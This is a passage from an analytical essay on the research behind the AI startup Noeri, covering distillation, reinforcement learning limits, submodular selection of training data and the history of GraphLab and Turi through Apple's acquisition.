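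A student of the same size that learned from ChatGPT's unfiltered paraphrases scored only 62.9 on the news sentences. When Jung and colleagues filtered ChatGPT's paraphrases the same way as the weak teacher's, that student's score rose to 64.1, about the same as the 64.0 their own student had reached before training on its own output. They did not try filtering and self-training together on ChatGPT's data. The experiment therefore shows that a weak teacher can be good enough, but not whether a strong one would have been better with the same treatment.

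The method depends on a job being easier to check than to do. Software can detect fairly well whether two sentences mean the same thing, partly because people have labelled many thousands of sentence pairs to train such checkers. The insurer would need a program that reliably recognises a correct decision on a claim, and that program would already give it most of what it wanted.

### Alpaca and the limits of imitation

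Guestrin's best-known contribution to distillation, *Alpaca* (2023), was deliberately simple. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, a Stanford team that included Guestrin, tried to make an assistant from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 samples from a set of 175 human-written instructions with answers, and it generated 52,000 new ones for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight graphics chips and cost less than $100.

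Five of the students on the team then compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The price of under $600 became famous, though it leaves out what Meta had spent on training LLaMA. The team also warned that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which had stopped being the capital in 1974.

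That mistake turned out to be typical. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of models on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT, taking an authoritative tone in about 98% of their answers, compared with 57% for the original LLaMA. In one example, an imitator answers a technical question with a tidy list of differences that are all false.

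This looks bad for premise 1 until one reaches the other half of the experiment. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers of the kind found in Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, and trained models on those alone. The scores on that test were:

| Starting model | No imitation | Trained on broad conversations | Trained on similar questions |
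|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so narrow training closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened it. Noeri proposes narrow training, so the criticism in the paper's title applies more to Alpaca than to Noeri.

It does contain two warnings for a company with a narrow job. Gudibande and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has, so a student trained on answers containing facts it never learned may learn to guess confidently. They also found that starting from a better model helped far more than adding imitation data, so whoever builds a specialist still depends on whoever trains the base model. The crowd workers' mistake matters for premise 4. They preferred well-written errors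 because they lacked the time or knowledge to spot them, and a busy claims manager approving a new model from a page of sample answers could make the same mistake.

### Can training take a small model past its base?

A small model can also learn by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and doesn't require a large model's answers. If reinforcement learning could give a small model new abilities, Noeri's customers would depend much less on large models.

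Whether it can is a matter of dispute, and the dispute turns on a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has probability *s* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*

A model that solves a problem on 1% of its tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Researchers who want to know whether a model can solve a problem at all therefore let it try hundreds or thousands of times.

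Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on problems with checkable answers before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses explained little of this. The researchers checked the original model's working on the hardest school-maths problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, whereas distillation can give it new ones from the teacher.

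ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia paper that Choi co-wrote on a method called Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, supports the more hopeful view. It argued that the disappointing results came from fields such as mathematics, where the base models had already had a lot of training, and that long training across more varied tasks could improve a model further.

Reinforcement learning tends to get stuck when it runs for long enough, because the model settles on one way of answering and stops trying others. ProRL uses several methods to prevent this. It skips problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since the model learns by comparing successes with failures. It limits how far one update can change the model. It also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a saved reference copy, and from time to time replaces that copy with the current model, so that the penalty keeps training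 stable without holding the model close to where it started.

The resulting model has only 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an Nvidia report on prolonged training, gives average gains over the base model of 15.7% in mathematics, 25.9% on a set of hard science questions and 22.0% on following instructions. These gains are large for a model of this size, but they mostly measure how well it performs, not whether it can do anything new.

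Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, looked at exactly that question, and Choi and Ximing Lu were among the authors. They gave ProRL's model and its base up to 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions each could solve at least once. For the second version of ProRL's model:

- both models solved 2,388 questions;
- only the trained model solved 48;
- only the base model solved 175;
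- neither solved the remaining 793.

A question that a model gets right once in several thousand attempts can move between these groups by luck, but luck alone would hardly produce more than three losses for every gain. Most of the gains came outside mathematics, as ProRL would predict. Training did expand the range of problems the model could solve on a few kinds of puzzle, where the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts. Overall, though, training narrowed that range.

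For most businesses this may not matter much, because they ask the model only once per case, as an insurer would for a claim. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the base model was right on 12% of first attempts and the trained model on 96%, though both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* left open whether specialised training could make a model consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally. It clearly can when the tasks have a reliable automatic check.

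The loss would be more serious for the scientific customers Noeri hopes to attract. Someone searching for a new molecule can make thousands of attempts if a program or lab test can pick out the one that works, and may care a great deal about unusual answers. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but after 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model 40%. Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same base model and problems. Fine-tuning kept or widened the model's range on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four but often gave better first answers.

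Work from 2026 has not settled the argument. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But in another of the paper's experiments, training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper treats as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base if training presents the problems in a suitable order. Nvidia's researchers have become less optimistic about simply training for longer. In *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, they report that after thousands of steps ProRL's gains shrank and performance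 sometimes fell, so they turned to a method that makes more attempts per problem.

ProRL's base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned to reason through distillation, by training on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Reinforcement learning then made that ability much more reliable. This is a sensible way to build a specialist, but it starts with a large model, which further complicates using ProRL as evidence that small models can improve by themselves.

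### When general models catch up

Even a good specialist model can be a bad investment, because a general model may soon do the same job better. BloombergGPT is the usual example. *Several categories of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), a survey, describes it as a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on a wide range of financial data. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), it far outperformed the models it was compared with at judging the sentiment of financial text, and was the best of its size on general tests. Even then, a general model three and a half times as large beat it at picking out names in financial documents. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month, later beat it on several financial tests without special training in finance.

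Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, so most of the investment was tied to that one model. Noeri's specialist models would have an advantage, because a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep its examples and tests and repeat the training when a better base model appears. If retraining costs anything like Alpaca's $600, specialist models can also benefit from progress in general models.

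The training run is seldom the main expense, though. Suppose the insurer spends $50,000 to collect examples, train a claims model and test it properly, and the model saves two cents per claim. The insurer breaks even after 2.5 million claims. If a cheaper general model halves the saving after the first million, breaking even takes 4 million. Premise 1 is therefore much more likely to hold for a company with a huge volume of similar work than for one with a few thousand difficult cases a year.

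Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, shows how large the savings can be. According to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026), the cost of AI models pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June, meaning it spent about $1.50 to deliver each dollar of sales. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China.

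This is good evidence for the part of premise 1 about cost. It is weaker evidence about quality, since a company losing that much money might accept somewhat worse answers. It also provides little evidence about small models in particular, because Kimi K3 is a general model and Harvey saved money by building on open weights. Still, in 2023 Gudibande and colleagues thought the gap between open and closed models was too wide for cheap fine-tuning to close. Three years later, a company that serves lawyers could move to an open-weight base and stay in business, which suggests that open models are now close enough to the frontier for at least some demanding work.

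### Who may learn from whose answers

A company may have access to a good teacher model without having the right to train another model on its output. The Alpaca team had to forbid commercial use of their model because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial purposes only and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. West and colleagues got OpenAI's permission before releasing the text GPT-3 had generated.

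Such terms remain common. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic forbids customers to use its tools to build competing services. Anthropic said the policy is standard among model providers and helps keep frontier AI away from foreign adversaries. An investor in Mirendil, the startup that raised the money, said the labs are acting as "rational economic actors" when they deny customers the means to improve their own models.

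How much this hinders Noeri depends on what counts as competing. A model that sorts water-damage claims hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a company that sells self-improving AI to businesses might. The problem could also arise without anyone setting out to copy a model, because Noeri promises that a customer's AI "improves from its own traffic". If a closed model wrote the answers in that traffic, training a small replacement on them is distillation, and the customer would need to check its contract first.

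There are several ways around this, and Choi's earlier research helps with most of them. One is to use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows it. When West and colleagues tried two freely available models in place of GPT-3, workers accepted about 72% of their unfiltered entries, compared with 78.5% of GPT-3's, and a critic could probably have made up some of the difference. Jung and colleagues succeeded with GPT-2 XL as the teacher. Where a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning needs no text from a teacher, though the base model's licence still applies. The insurer can also use its own staff's decisions and corrections, which no model provider has a claim on, but it will have far fewer of these than the examples a large model could write in an afternoon.

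## Choosing which data to learn from

If an insurer's staff have time to annotate only 200 old claims, they have to choose which 200. A model trained mostly on claims for burst pipes will learn little about other kinds of claims. Guestrin worked on a general version of this problem in the 2000s with Andreas Krause, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and is now on Noeri's founding team. They studied where to put a few expensive sensors so that they would learn as much as possible about a lake or a network of pipes.

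### Diminishing returns

Suppose there are three possible sensors and enough money for two. Sensor A covers points 1 to 4, B covers points 3 to 5, and C covers points 5 and 6. The greedy method repeatedly picks the sensor that adds the most new points, and never revises a choice. It starts with A, which covers four points. B covers more points than C, but A already covers two of them, so B would add only one new point and C would add two. The method therefore picks C, and the two sensors cover all six points.

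B would have been worth three points at the start and was worth only one after A. A score is submodular if it always behaves like this, so that each addition helps less (or at least no more) the more one already has. Write *F*(*S*) for the score of a set *S*, and *S* + *x* for that set with *x* added. Then *F* is submodular if, whenever a set *T* contains everything in *S* and *x* is in neither,

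*F*(*S* + *x*) − *F*(*S*) ≥ *F*(*T* + *x*) − *F*(*T*)

With *S* empty, *T* containing only A, and B as the addition, this says that 3 ≥ 1.

The greedy method can miss the best answer. Suppose the alternatives to A were D, which covers points 1, 2 and 5, and E, which covers 3, 4 and 6. The method would still start with A and cover only five points, while D and E together cover six. Trying every combination would find the best answer, but there are more than 10⁶³ ways to place 20 sensors among 12,000 locations.

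In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that choosing *k* items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best score possible with any *k* items. The guarantee applies when the score is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when an item is added, and when every item counts equally toward the limit of *k*.

The proof is short. At any stage there is a gap between the current score and the best one. Adding all *k* of the best items would close it. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of them separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close a *k*th of it. The greedy method picks something at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap, and after *k* steps the remaining share is at most

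(1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* ≤ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37

With two sensors the guarantee is 75%, and the greedy choice of A and D reached five points out of six, or 83%.

### Water pipes and blogs

In *Cost-Effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007), Jure Leskovec, Krause, Guestrin and colleagues applied this to placing sensors in a city's drinking-water network to detect contamination before it reached many people, and to choosing which blogs to read to hear about big stories early. In both cases, something spreads through a network and the observer wants to catch it near its source. A sensor's score is the number of people its alarm would protect, and a blog's score is the number of posts about a story that appear after the blog's own post. Only the best sensor or blog in the set counts for each event, so adding more brings diminishing returns.

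The water network had 12,527 junctions, and the researchers used 3.6 million simulated contaminations. Even the greedy method is slow at this size, because in every round it recomputes what each remaining location would add. Lazy evaluation avoids most of that work. Since gains can only shrink, a location's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The program sorts the locations by their last computed gain and recomputes only the one at the top. If it stays at the top, no other location can add more. In the six-point example, a sensor covering only point 2 could never add more than one point, so once the program has computed that C adds two, it can skip that sensor. Lazy evaluation cut the time to choose 20 water sensors from about 30 hours to about one, without weakening the guarantee. In a 2006 competition among 13 teams, the group's placements scored 24% higher than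 the runner-up's.

The blog experiment used 45,000 blogs and 10.5 million posts from 2006. The best simple rule, picking the blogs with the most links, did about 45% worse than the researchers' method. But the method favoured large blogs, and the first ten it chose published more than 21,000 posts that year. When the researchers accounted for the number of posts to read, the method chose different blogs, many of which summarised what others had found. It then needed only 1,500 posts to reach a score that had previously required 10,710, though the chosen blogs picked up stories about three days later. An insurer choosing claims to annotate would face the same tradeoff if a disputed flood claim took an hour and a stolen bicycle took two minutes.

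The score can also be wrong in a way that makes the greedy method fail. An attacker who knows where the sensors are will contaminate the water where detection is slowest, so the city should care about its worst case. Suppose one sensor detects the first of two possible attacks at once but never the second, another does the reverse, and a third detects both slowly. With money for two sensors, the greedy method picks the slow one first, because it is the only one that improves the worst case on its own. It can then add only one fast sensor, so the other attack is still detected slowly. The two fast sensors together would have detected either attack at once, but neither improves the worst case without the other. Returns therefore increase, and the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

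Krause, Guestrin and colleagues solved this with an algorithm called Saturate. It sets a target level of protection and caps the score for each attack at that level. The capped score is submodular again, so the greedy method works on it, and the algorithm raises or lowers the target until it finds the highest level it can reach. With 25 sensors in the water network, Saturate's worst-case detection time was 60% lower than that of a standard random-search method. The plain greedy method did not improve the worst case at all. A company that chooses training examples to raise average accuracy could similarly neglect a rare type of fraud.

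### Selecting examples for a language model

Training examples can overlap just as sensors can. In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) studied this overlap in test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters for each input. For each prompt, their program searches a large collection of text for useful passages and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. Krause was the senior author, and Jonas Hübotter is also on Noeri's founding team.

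The usual way to find such passages is to take the nearest neighbours, those whose embeddings are most similar to the prompt's. If someone asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has, the two nearest passages give his age and his date of birth, which are largely the same information. The researchers' method, SIFT, instead picks a passage that gives his age and one that says he has five children.

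SIFT estimates how uncertain the model would still be about its response after training on a given set of passages, and adds whichever passage lowers this the most. The estimate is

uncertainty = *k*(*p*, *p*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here *k*(*p*, *p*), the prompt's similarity to itself, is 1. The list **k** holds each chosen passage's similarity to the prompt, and the table **K** holds the passages' similarities to one another. **I** is the identity matrix, and the constant λ sets how much repetition is worth. Because of **K**, a passage that resembles an earlier choice counts for less.

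When λ is 0.01, as in the main experiments, a first passage with a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.37. Adding a near-copy of that passage, equally similar to the prompt, lowers it only to 0.36. Adding instead a passage with a similarity of 0.5 to the prompt and none to the first passage lowers it to 0.12.

SIFT is also a greedy method, so the 63% guarantee applies to it if the reduction in uncertainty is submodular. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that exceptions can exist in theory, but they found diminishing returns in their data. The guarantee applies to the estimated uncertainty, though, which had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the model's actual error.

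They tested SIFT on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with 210 million passages to choose from. For each prompt they shortlisted the 200 nearest neighbours, and SIFT chose 50 from the list. The figures below show the average next-token penalty of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, as a percentage of its penalty without the extra training, so lower is better.

| Kind of text | Nearest neighbours | SIFT |
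|---|---|---|
| Grant applications (NIH) | 84.9 | 53.8 |
| US patents | 80.3 | 62.9 |
| Computer code | 42.1 | 30.0 |
| Web pages | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Court opinions | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| School maths | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Whole collection | 78.3 | 73.5 |

Training 50 times on the single nearest passage gave 133.3, so redundant examples can make a model perform worse than it would with no training. SIFT avoided this, but did no better than nearest neighbours on court opinions or school maths.

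Training on data selected by SIFT also helped a small model outperform a larger one. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached a penalty of 0.595 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.629 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. This gives premise 1 some support, although only the small model had access to the 210 million passages, and predicting text is an indirect measure of how well a model does a job.

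### Generating the examples that are missing

SIFT can only choose from passages that already exist. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, looked for gaps in a training set and had a language model write examples to fill them. Choi was the senior author. Jaehun Jung, the lead author, had also led the work on distilling from a weak teacher.

To find the gaps, they needed a measure of how varied a set of examples is. They used gradients. An example's gradient is the list of small changes that training on it would make to a model's parameters. If two examples would push the parameters in the same direction, training on one teaches the model much of what it would learn from the other. The researchers computed gradients with a model of only half a billion parameters, compressed each one to 1,024 numbers and measured how similar they were to one another. Their score, G-Vendi,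 is

G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ (unrelated to SIFT's λ) are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of examples. They show what share of the variation lies in each independent direction. The result can be read as the number of truly different examples. Four identical examples score 1, and four completely unrelated ones score 4. Three identical examples and one unrelated one score about 1.75, because the eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼.

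Jung and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts how well a model performs after training. They had a large model write 1.5 million maths problems and 1.5 million logic questions that ask whether one statement follows from another. From these they drew 300 training sets that differed in size and variety, and trained a small model on each. Among maths sets of 100,000 problems, the ranking by G-Vendi closely matched the ranking by the trained models' performance on seven unfamiliar tests, with a correlation of 0.90. The same kind of score computed from embeddings had a correlation of 0.75. Models trained on a varied set of 10,000 problems often did better than models trained on a more repetitive set of 100,000.

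Embeddings did worse because they reflect a problem's topic. For a problem about children collecting Pokémon cards, the nearest problem by embedding was also about Pokémon cards. The nearest by gradient was about lemons but had much the same solution.

A second experiment shows how much this confusion can harm a model's performance. The researchers made one set of maths problems from 10,000 starting problems and 100 invented characters, and another from 100 starting problems and 10,000 characters, so the first set varied more in its reasoning and the second more in its stories. A model trained on 10,000 problems from the first set scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi rated the first set as more varied, but the embedding score favoured the second, so a company that chose its training data by the embedding score would have trained the weaker model.

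Prismatic Synthesis uses gradients to choose which new examples to keep. The program groups the existing examples by gradient and has a language model write more in the same style. The program keeps only the new examples that fall into the smaller groups, then regroups everything and repeats the process. For maths, a 32-billion-parameter model attempted each new problem three times, and the program accepted an answer if at least two attempts agreed. This produced a million problems without anyone checking an answer by hand.

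A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected problems averaged 75.3% on seven maths tests, while a model of the same size that had learned from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 averaged 72.8%. The two training sets differed in more than variety, so a fairer test compares ways of generating data from the same kind of starting material. In that test, performance kept improving with the selection step as more problems were added. Without it, performance levelled off between 50,000 and 100,000 problems, even when the prompts included invented characters to add variety.

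### How little labelled data is enough?

Noeri tells customers that their AI will improve "with little labeled data needed", and says it builds systems that "generate their own data and curricula". Choi and four others on its founding team worked on SIFT or Prismatic Synthesis, so the company will probably use methods like these. That does not establish how well those methods would work on a customer's files.

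The research gives the claim some support if "labelled" means labelled by people. SIFT trained on ordinary text, where the next word serves as the label, and Prismatic Synthesis generated its own answers. But both methods started with a lot of data. SIFT had 210 million passages, and its advantage over nearest neighbours shrank when the researchers gave it a smaller collection. Prismatic Synthesis began with 94,000 existing maths problems and 103,000 labelled logic questions. Neither paper shows how its method would perform for an insurer with only a few hundred annotated claims.

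Generated answers would also be harder to trust. Correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number, while wrong ones tend to differ, so agreement is a fairly good sign that an answer is right. But a model that has misunderstood an exclusion in a flood policy may reject the same valid claim three times out of three. The program would accept that answer because the attempts agree, and train the next model on it. Someone who knows the policy would still have to check a sample, preferably one that covers the unusual cases.

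Variety may also help a specialist less than the main results suggest. Jung and colleagues found that the number of examples mattered more than their variety on tests that resembled the training data. Most of an insurer's new claims will resemble its old ones, so a large, somewhat repetitive archive could work well. Variety would help more when storms cause a kind of damage the insurer has rarely seen. G-Vendi alone can't settle the trade-off, because it doesn't measure quality, and a varied collection of bad decisions could score well.

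The case for careful selection is stronger in science, where a label may take a day of laboratory work. Stanford's *Catalyzing Discovery* describes Choi turning to scientific research, where many fields have little data. Choosing the next experiment is close to Guestrin and Krause's original problem, since each measurement is expensive and a badly chosen one mostly repeats an earlier result. But in maths, researchers needed hundreds of training runs and a set of ready-made tests to show that gradients were a better guide than embeddings. A new scientific field may have no such tests, and its researchers could spend much of their budget before learning that they had used the wrong measure.

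## Graph computation: GraphLab, Turi and the sale to Apple

Lazy evaluation saved Guestrin's group much computing by skipping sensors that could not have changed the choice. GraphLab, which the group began at Carnegie Mellon in 2009, similarly reduced the computing needed for machine learning on a cluster, a set of computers that share one job. It was open source, so anyone could use and change the code.

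The usual tool for such jobs was MapReduce, best known through a free version called Hadoop. A programmer writes a "map" step, which handles each record separately, and a "reduce" step, which combines the results. This works well for counting words in a billion documents, because a computer can count the words in one document without using the others.

A common method for predicting how people will rate films describes every viewer and every film by a short list of numbers. It calculates each viewer's numbers from the films they rated, then each film's numbers from its viewers, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In *Distributed GraphLab*, Low, Bickson and colleagues (2012) explain why MapReduce is wasteful for this method. If a viewer has rated 100 films, the map step does no arithmetic and just writes out 100 copies of that viewer's data, one per film. The next round does the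 same. Systems that work in rounds also have to wait for the slowest computer each time, and they keep recomputing numbers that have stopped changing.

### One vertex at a time

GraphLab stores its data on a graph, a set of items called vertices and the links between them. The programmer writes an update function that reads one vertex and its neighbours, computes new values, and returns a list of vertices that now need updating. A scheduler keeps the list and sets the order of updates, and the programmer can give some vertices priority. The program stops when the list is empty.

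Low and colleagues illustrate this with PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. A page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it:

*R*(*v*) = α/*n* + (1 − α) × Σ *R*(*u*)/*L*(*u*)

The sum covers every page *u* that links to page *v*. *L*(*u*) is the number of links on page *u*, *n* is the number of pages, and α is the chance that a reader jumps to a random page instead of following a link. Suppose α is 0.15 and there are three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. All three start with a score of 0.333 and are on the scheduler's list.

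1. A receives C's whole score, so its new score is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.333 = 0.333. Nothing has changed, so A's neighbours need no extra update.
2. B receives half of A's score and drops to 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.167 = 0.192.
3. C receives the other half of A's score and all of B's, which gives 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.167 + 0.192) = 0.355.
4. C's score has changed, so A goes back on the list and rises to about 0.35. That puts B and C back on the list too.

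The scores settle at 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. In step 3, a system that works in rounds would have used B's old score and given C 0.475, which is further from its final score. Using the newest values doesn't help at every step, but it usually saves time overall. The scheduler saves more time. When Low and colleagues ran PageRank this way, most pages needed only one update and about 3% needed more than ten.

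Trouble starts when two computers update neighbouring vertices at the same moment, since one may read a value that the other is still changing. GraphLab can guarantee that the result is one that some sequence of single updates would also have produced. The programmer chooses how much protection the job needs:

- Full consistency keeps every other update away from the vertex, its links and its neighbours.
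- Edge consistency lets an update change the vertex and its links but only read the neighbours, so vertices can run together unless they share a link. This is enough for PageRank.
- Vertex consistency protects only the vertex itself, so every vertex can run at once.

One way to enforce edge consistency is to colour the graph so that no two neighbours share a colour, then update one colour at a time. A graph of film ratings needs only two colours, because every link joins a viewer to a film. When Low and colleagues ran a version of the ratings program without enforcing consistency, its error jumped around instead of settling.

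The researchers tested GraphLab on up to 64 rented machines with a total of 512 processor cores. It ran the film-rating job 40 to 60 times faster than Hadoop, and a job that sorts names into types such as foods and religions 20 to 30 times faster. Hadoop was slow at this kind of work, though. Compared with programs the researchers had written specially for each job, GraphLab was slightly faster on film ratings and clearly slower on names. The names job also ran only three times faster with 16 times as many machines, because the machines spent so much time sending each other data.

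### Splitting the busiest vertices

Links in real-world graphs are very unevenly distributed. On Twitter in those years, nearly half the links involved 1% of the accounts. GraphLab assigned each vertex to one machine, so a single machine had to process all the links of a celebrity with a million followers while others sat idle.

*PowerGraph* (Gonzalez, Low and colleagues, 2012) solved this by dividing the links among machines instead of the vertices. A vertex has a copy on every machine that holds any of its links. An update has three stages. In the gather stage, each machine adds up the contributions from its share of the celebrity's links and sends the total to a master copy. In the apply stage, the master combines these totals, computes the new value and sends it to the other copies. In the scatter stage, each machine uses the new value to update its links and mark neighbours that need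 recomputing. The method works whenever the order of adding does not matter, as in PageRank.

If *p* machines receive the links at random, a vertex with *d* links will on average have this many copies:

copies = *p* × (1 − (1 − 1/*p*)*ᵈ*)

With 64 machines, a vertex with three links has about three copies, and one with a million links has 64. Assigning whole vertices to machines at random would instead make about 98% of all links run between two machines, including about 984,000 of the million links.

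Gonzalez and colleagues compared the time for one round of PageRank on the Twitter graph with published times for other systems on similar graphs. The Twitter graph had about 40 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. Spark is a newer system that can keep data in memory between rounds, and Twister is a version of MapReduce for repeated computations.

| System | Processor cores | Seconds per round |
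|---|---|---|
| Hadoop | 400 | 198 |
| Spark | 100 | 97.4 |
| Twister | 256 | 36 |
| PowerGraph | 512 | 3.6 |

With a similar number of cores, PowerGraph was between three and eight times faster than Spark. The 27-fold difference here is with five times as many cores as Spark. The paper also mentions GraphChi, a version of GraphLab from Guestrin's group that runs on a single PC. GraphChi took 158 seconds, much slower than PowerGraph but faster than Hadoop on 400 cores.

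### One laptop against the cluster

The GraphChi result pointed to a problem with the whole field. In *Scalability! But at what COST?*, McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015) asked how many cores a system needs before it beats a competent program running on one core. They wrote simple programs for standard graph problems and ran them on a good laptop. The cluster times came from a 2014 paper led by Joseph Gonzalez, who had also led the work on PowerGraph, so GraphLab was in friendly hands. These are the times in seconds for 20 rounds of PageRank on the Twitter graph and on a larger graph of British web pages:

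| System | Cores | Twitter | British web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,759 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 833 |
| Laptop, simple program | 1 | 300 | 651 |
| Laptop, links in a better order | 1 | 242 | 256 |

The laptop read the links from its drive in both tests. With the reordered Twitter graph in memory, its time fell to 110 seconds. Sorting the links took another 179 seconds, which is worthwhile if the program uses the sorted file more than once. GraphLab needed 512 cores to beat the laptop's in-memory speed.

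The gap was even wider for finding which accounts are connected to each other, directly or through others. GraphLab took 242 seconds. The laptop took 153 seconds with the same method and 15 with a better one, which reads through the list of links once. The better method does not fit a system in which the computation at each vertex can use only information from its neighbours. GraphLab's users therefore lost time to its restrictions as well as to the traffic between machines.

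McSherry and colleagues admit that their comparisons are "neither perfect nor always fair". The Twitter graph is under 6 gigabytes, so it fits easily on a laptop, and PageRank does very little arithmetic per link. GraphLab did better where each update involved more work. Low and colleagues had estimated that their film-rating program, running on 64 machines, took about 12 times the ideal time with lists of five numbers, but only about five times the ideal with lists of 100. GraphLab also saved users programming work. In a test that sorted the words of Wikipedia into topics, PowerGraph processed 110 million words a second with 200 lines of the user's own code, while a system built for that one job processed 150 million on somewhat fewer cores. Many companies would accept the slower speed to avoid hiring someone to write the faster system.

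Noeri has not connected this episode to its own plans, but the criticism applies to anyone who sells an elaborate system. Noeri promises to measure its gains on a customer's own traffic, but it is easy to improve on a badly set up system. The insurer should also find out how well a cheap general model does the job with one carefully written instruction, since that is the equivalent of the laptop.

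### From GraphLab to Turi

Guestrin turned the project into a company, also called GraphLab, in 2013, a year after he moved to the University of Washington. *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, a profile on the financial website Zonebourse, lists Gonzalez, Danny Bickson and Jay Gu as his co-founders. According to a conference biography from MLconf, Guestrin was chief executive while still a professor, an arrangement similar to his current one at Noeri and Stanford.

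Madrona and NEA, both investors in Noeri, provided GraphLab's first $6.75 million, according to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle. GraphLab raised another $18.5 million in January 2015, and VentureBeat lists Opus Capital Ventures and Vulcan Capital as investors alongside Madrona and NEA. The company renamed itself Dato around the same time. Datto, a data-backup firm in Connecticut, complained within weeks, and after a long trademark dispute Dato became Turi shortly before its sale to Apple.

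By then, Turi's products went well beyond graphs. Its main program, GraphLab Create, helped programmers build software that recommends products, detects fraud, predicts which customers will leave or judges whether a review is favourable. Turi also sold Turi Distributed and Turi Predictive Services. VentureBeat names Adobe, Automattic, ExxonMobil, Pandora, PayPal and Zillow among its customers. According to GeekWire, Turi's selling point was that applications built with it would scale and tune themselves automatically. That resembles premise 2 of Noeri's bet, although Turi's software adjusted conventional prediction programs, while Noeri's has to adjust instructions, tools and language models. Those involve far more things to change, and good results are harder to measure.

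GeekWire first reported the sale to Apple in August 2016. Its unnamed sources put the price at around $200 million, roughly eight times the amount invested. Meyer (2016) repeats the figure in *Apple Buys a Machine-Learning Startup For a Reported $200 Million* but credits GeekWire, so the article is not independent evidence of the price. Apple confirmed the purchase with its standard statement that it does not generally discuss its purpose or plans, and Guestrin declined to comment.

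### What happened to the product

In its statement, Apple did not say whether Turi's customers could keep buying the software or getting support for it. Neither GeekWire nor VentureBeat reported what would happen to existing contracts. Customers could still use SFrame, the engine inside GraphLab Create, because Turi had already published its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The original GraphLab code was also open. But companies would have had to maintain the open code themselves, and those that relied on the rest of the product would have had to rebuild it or find another supplier.

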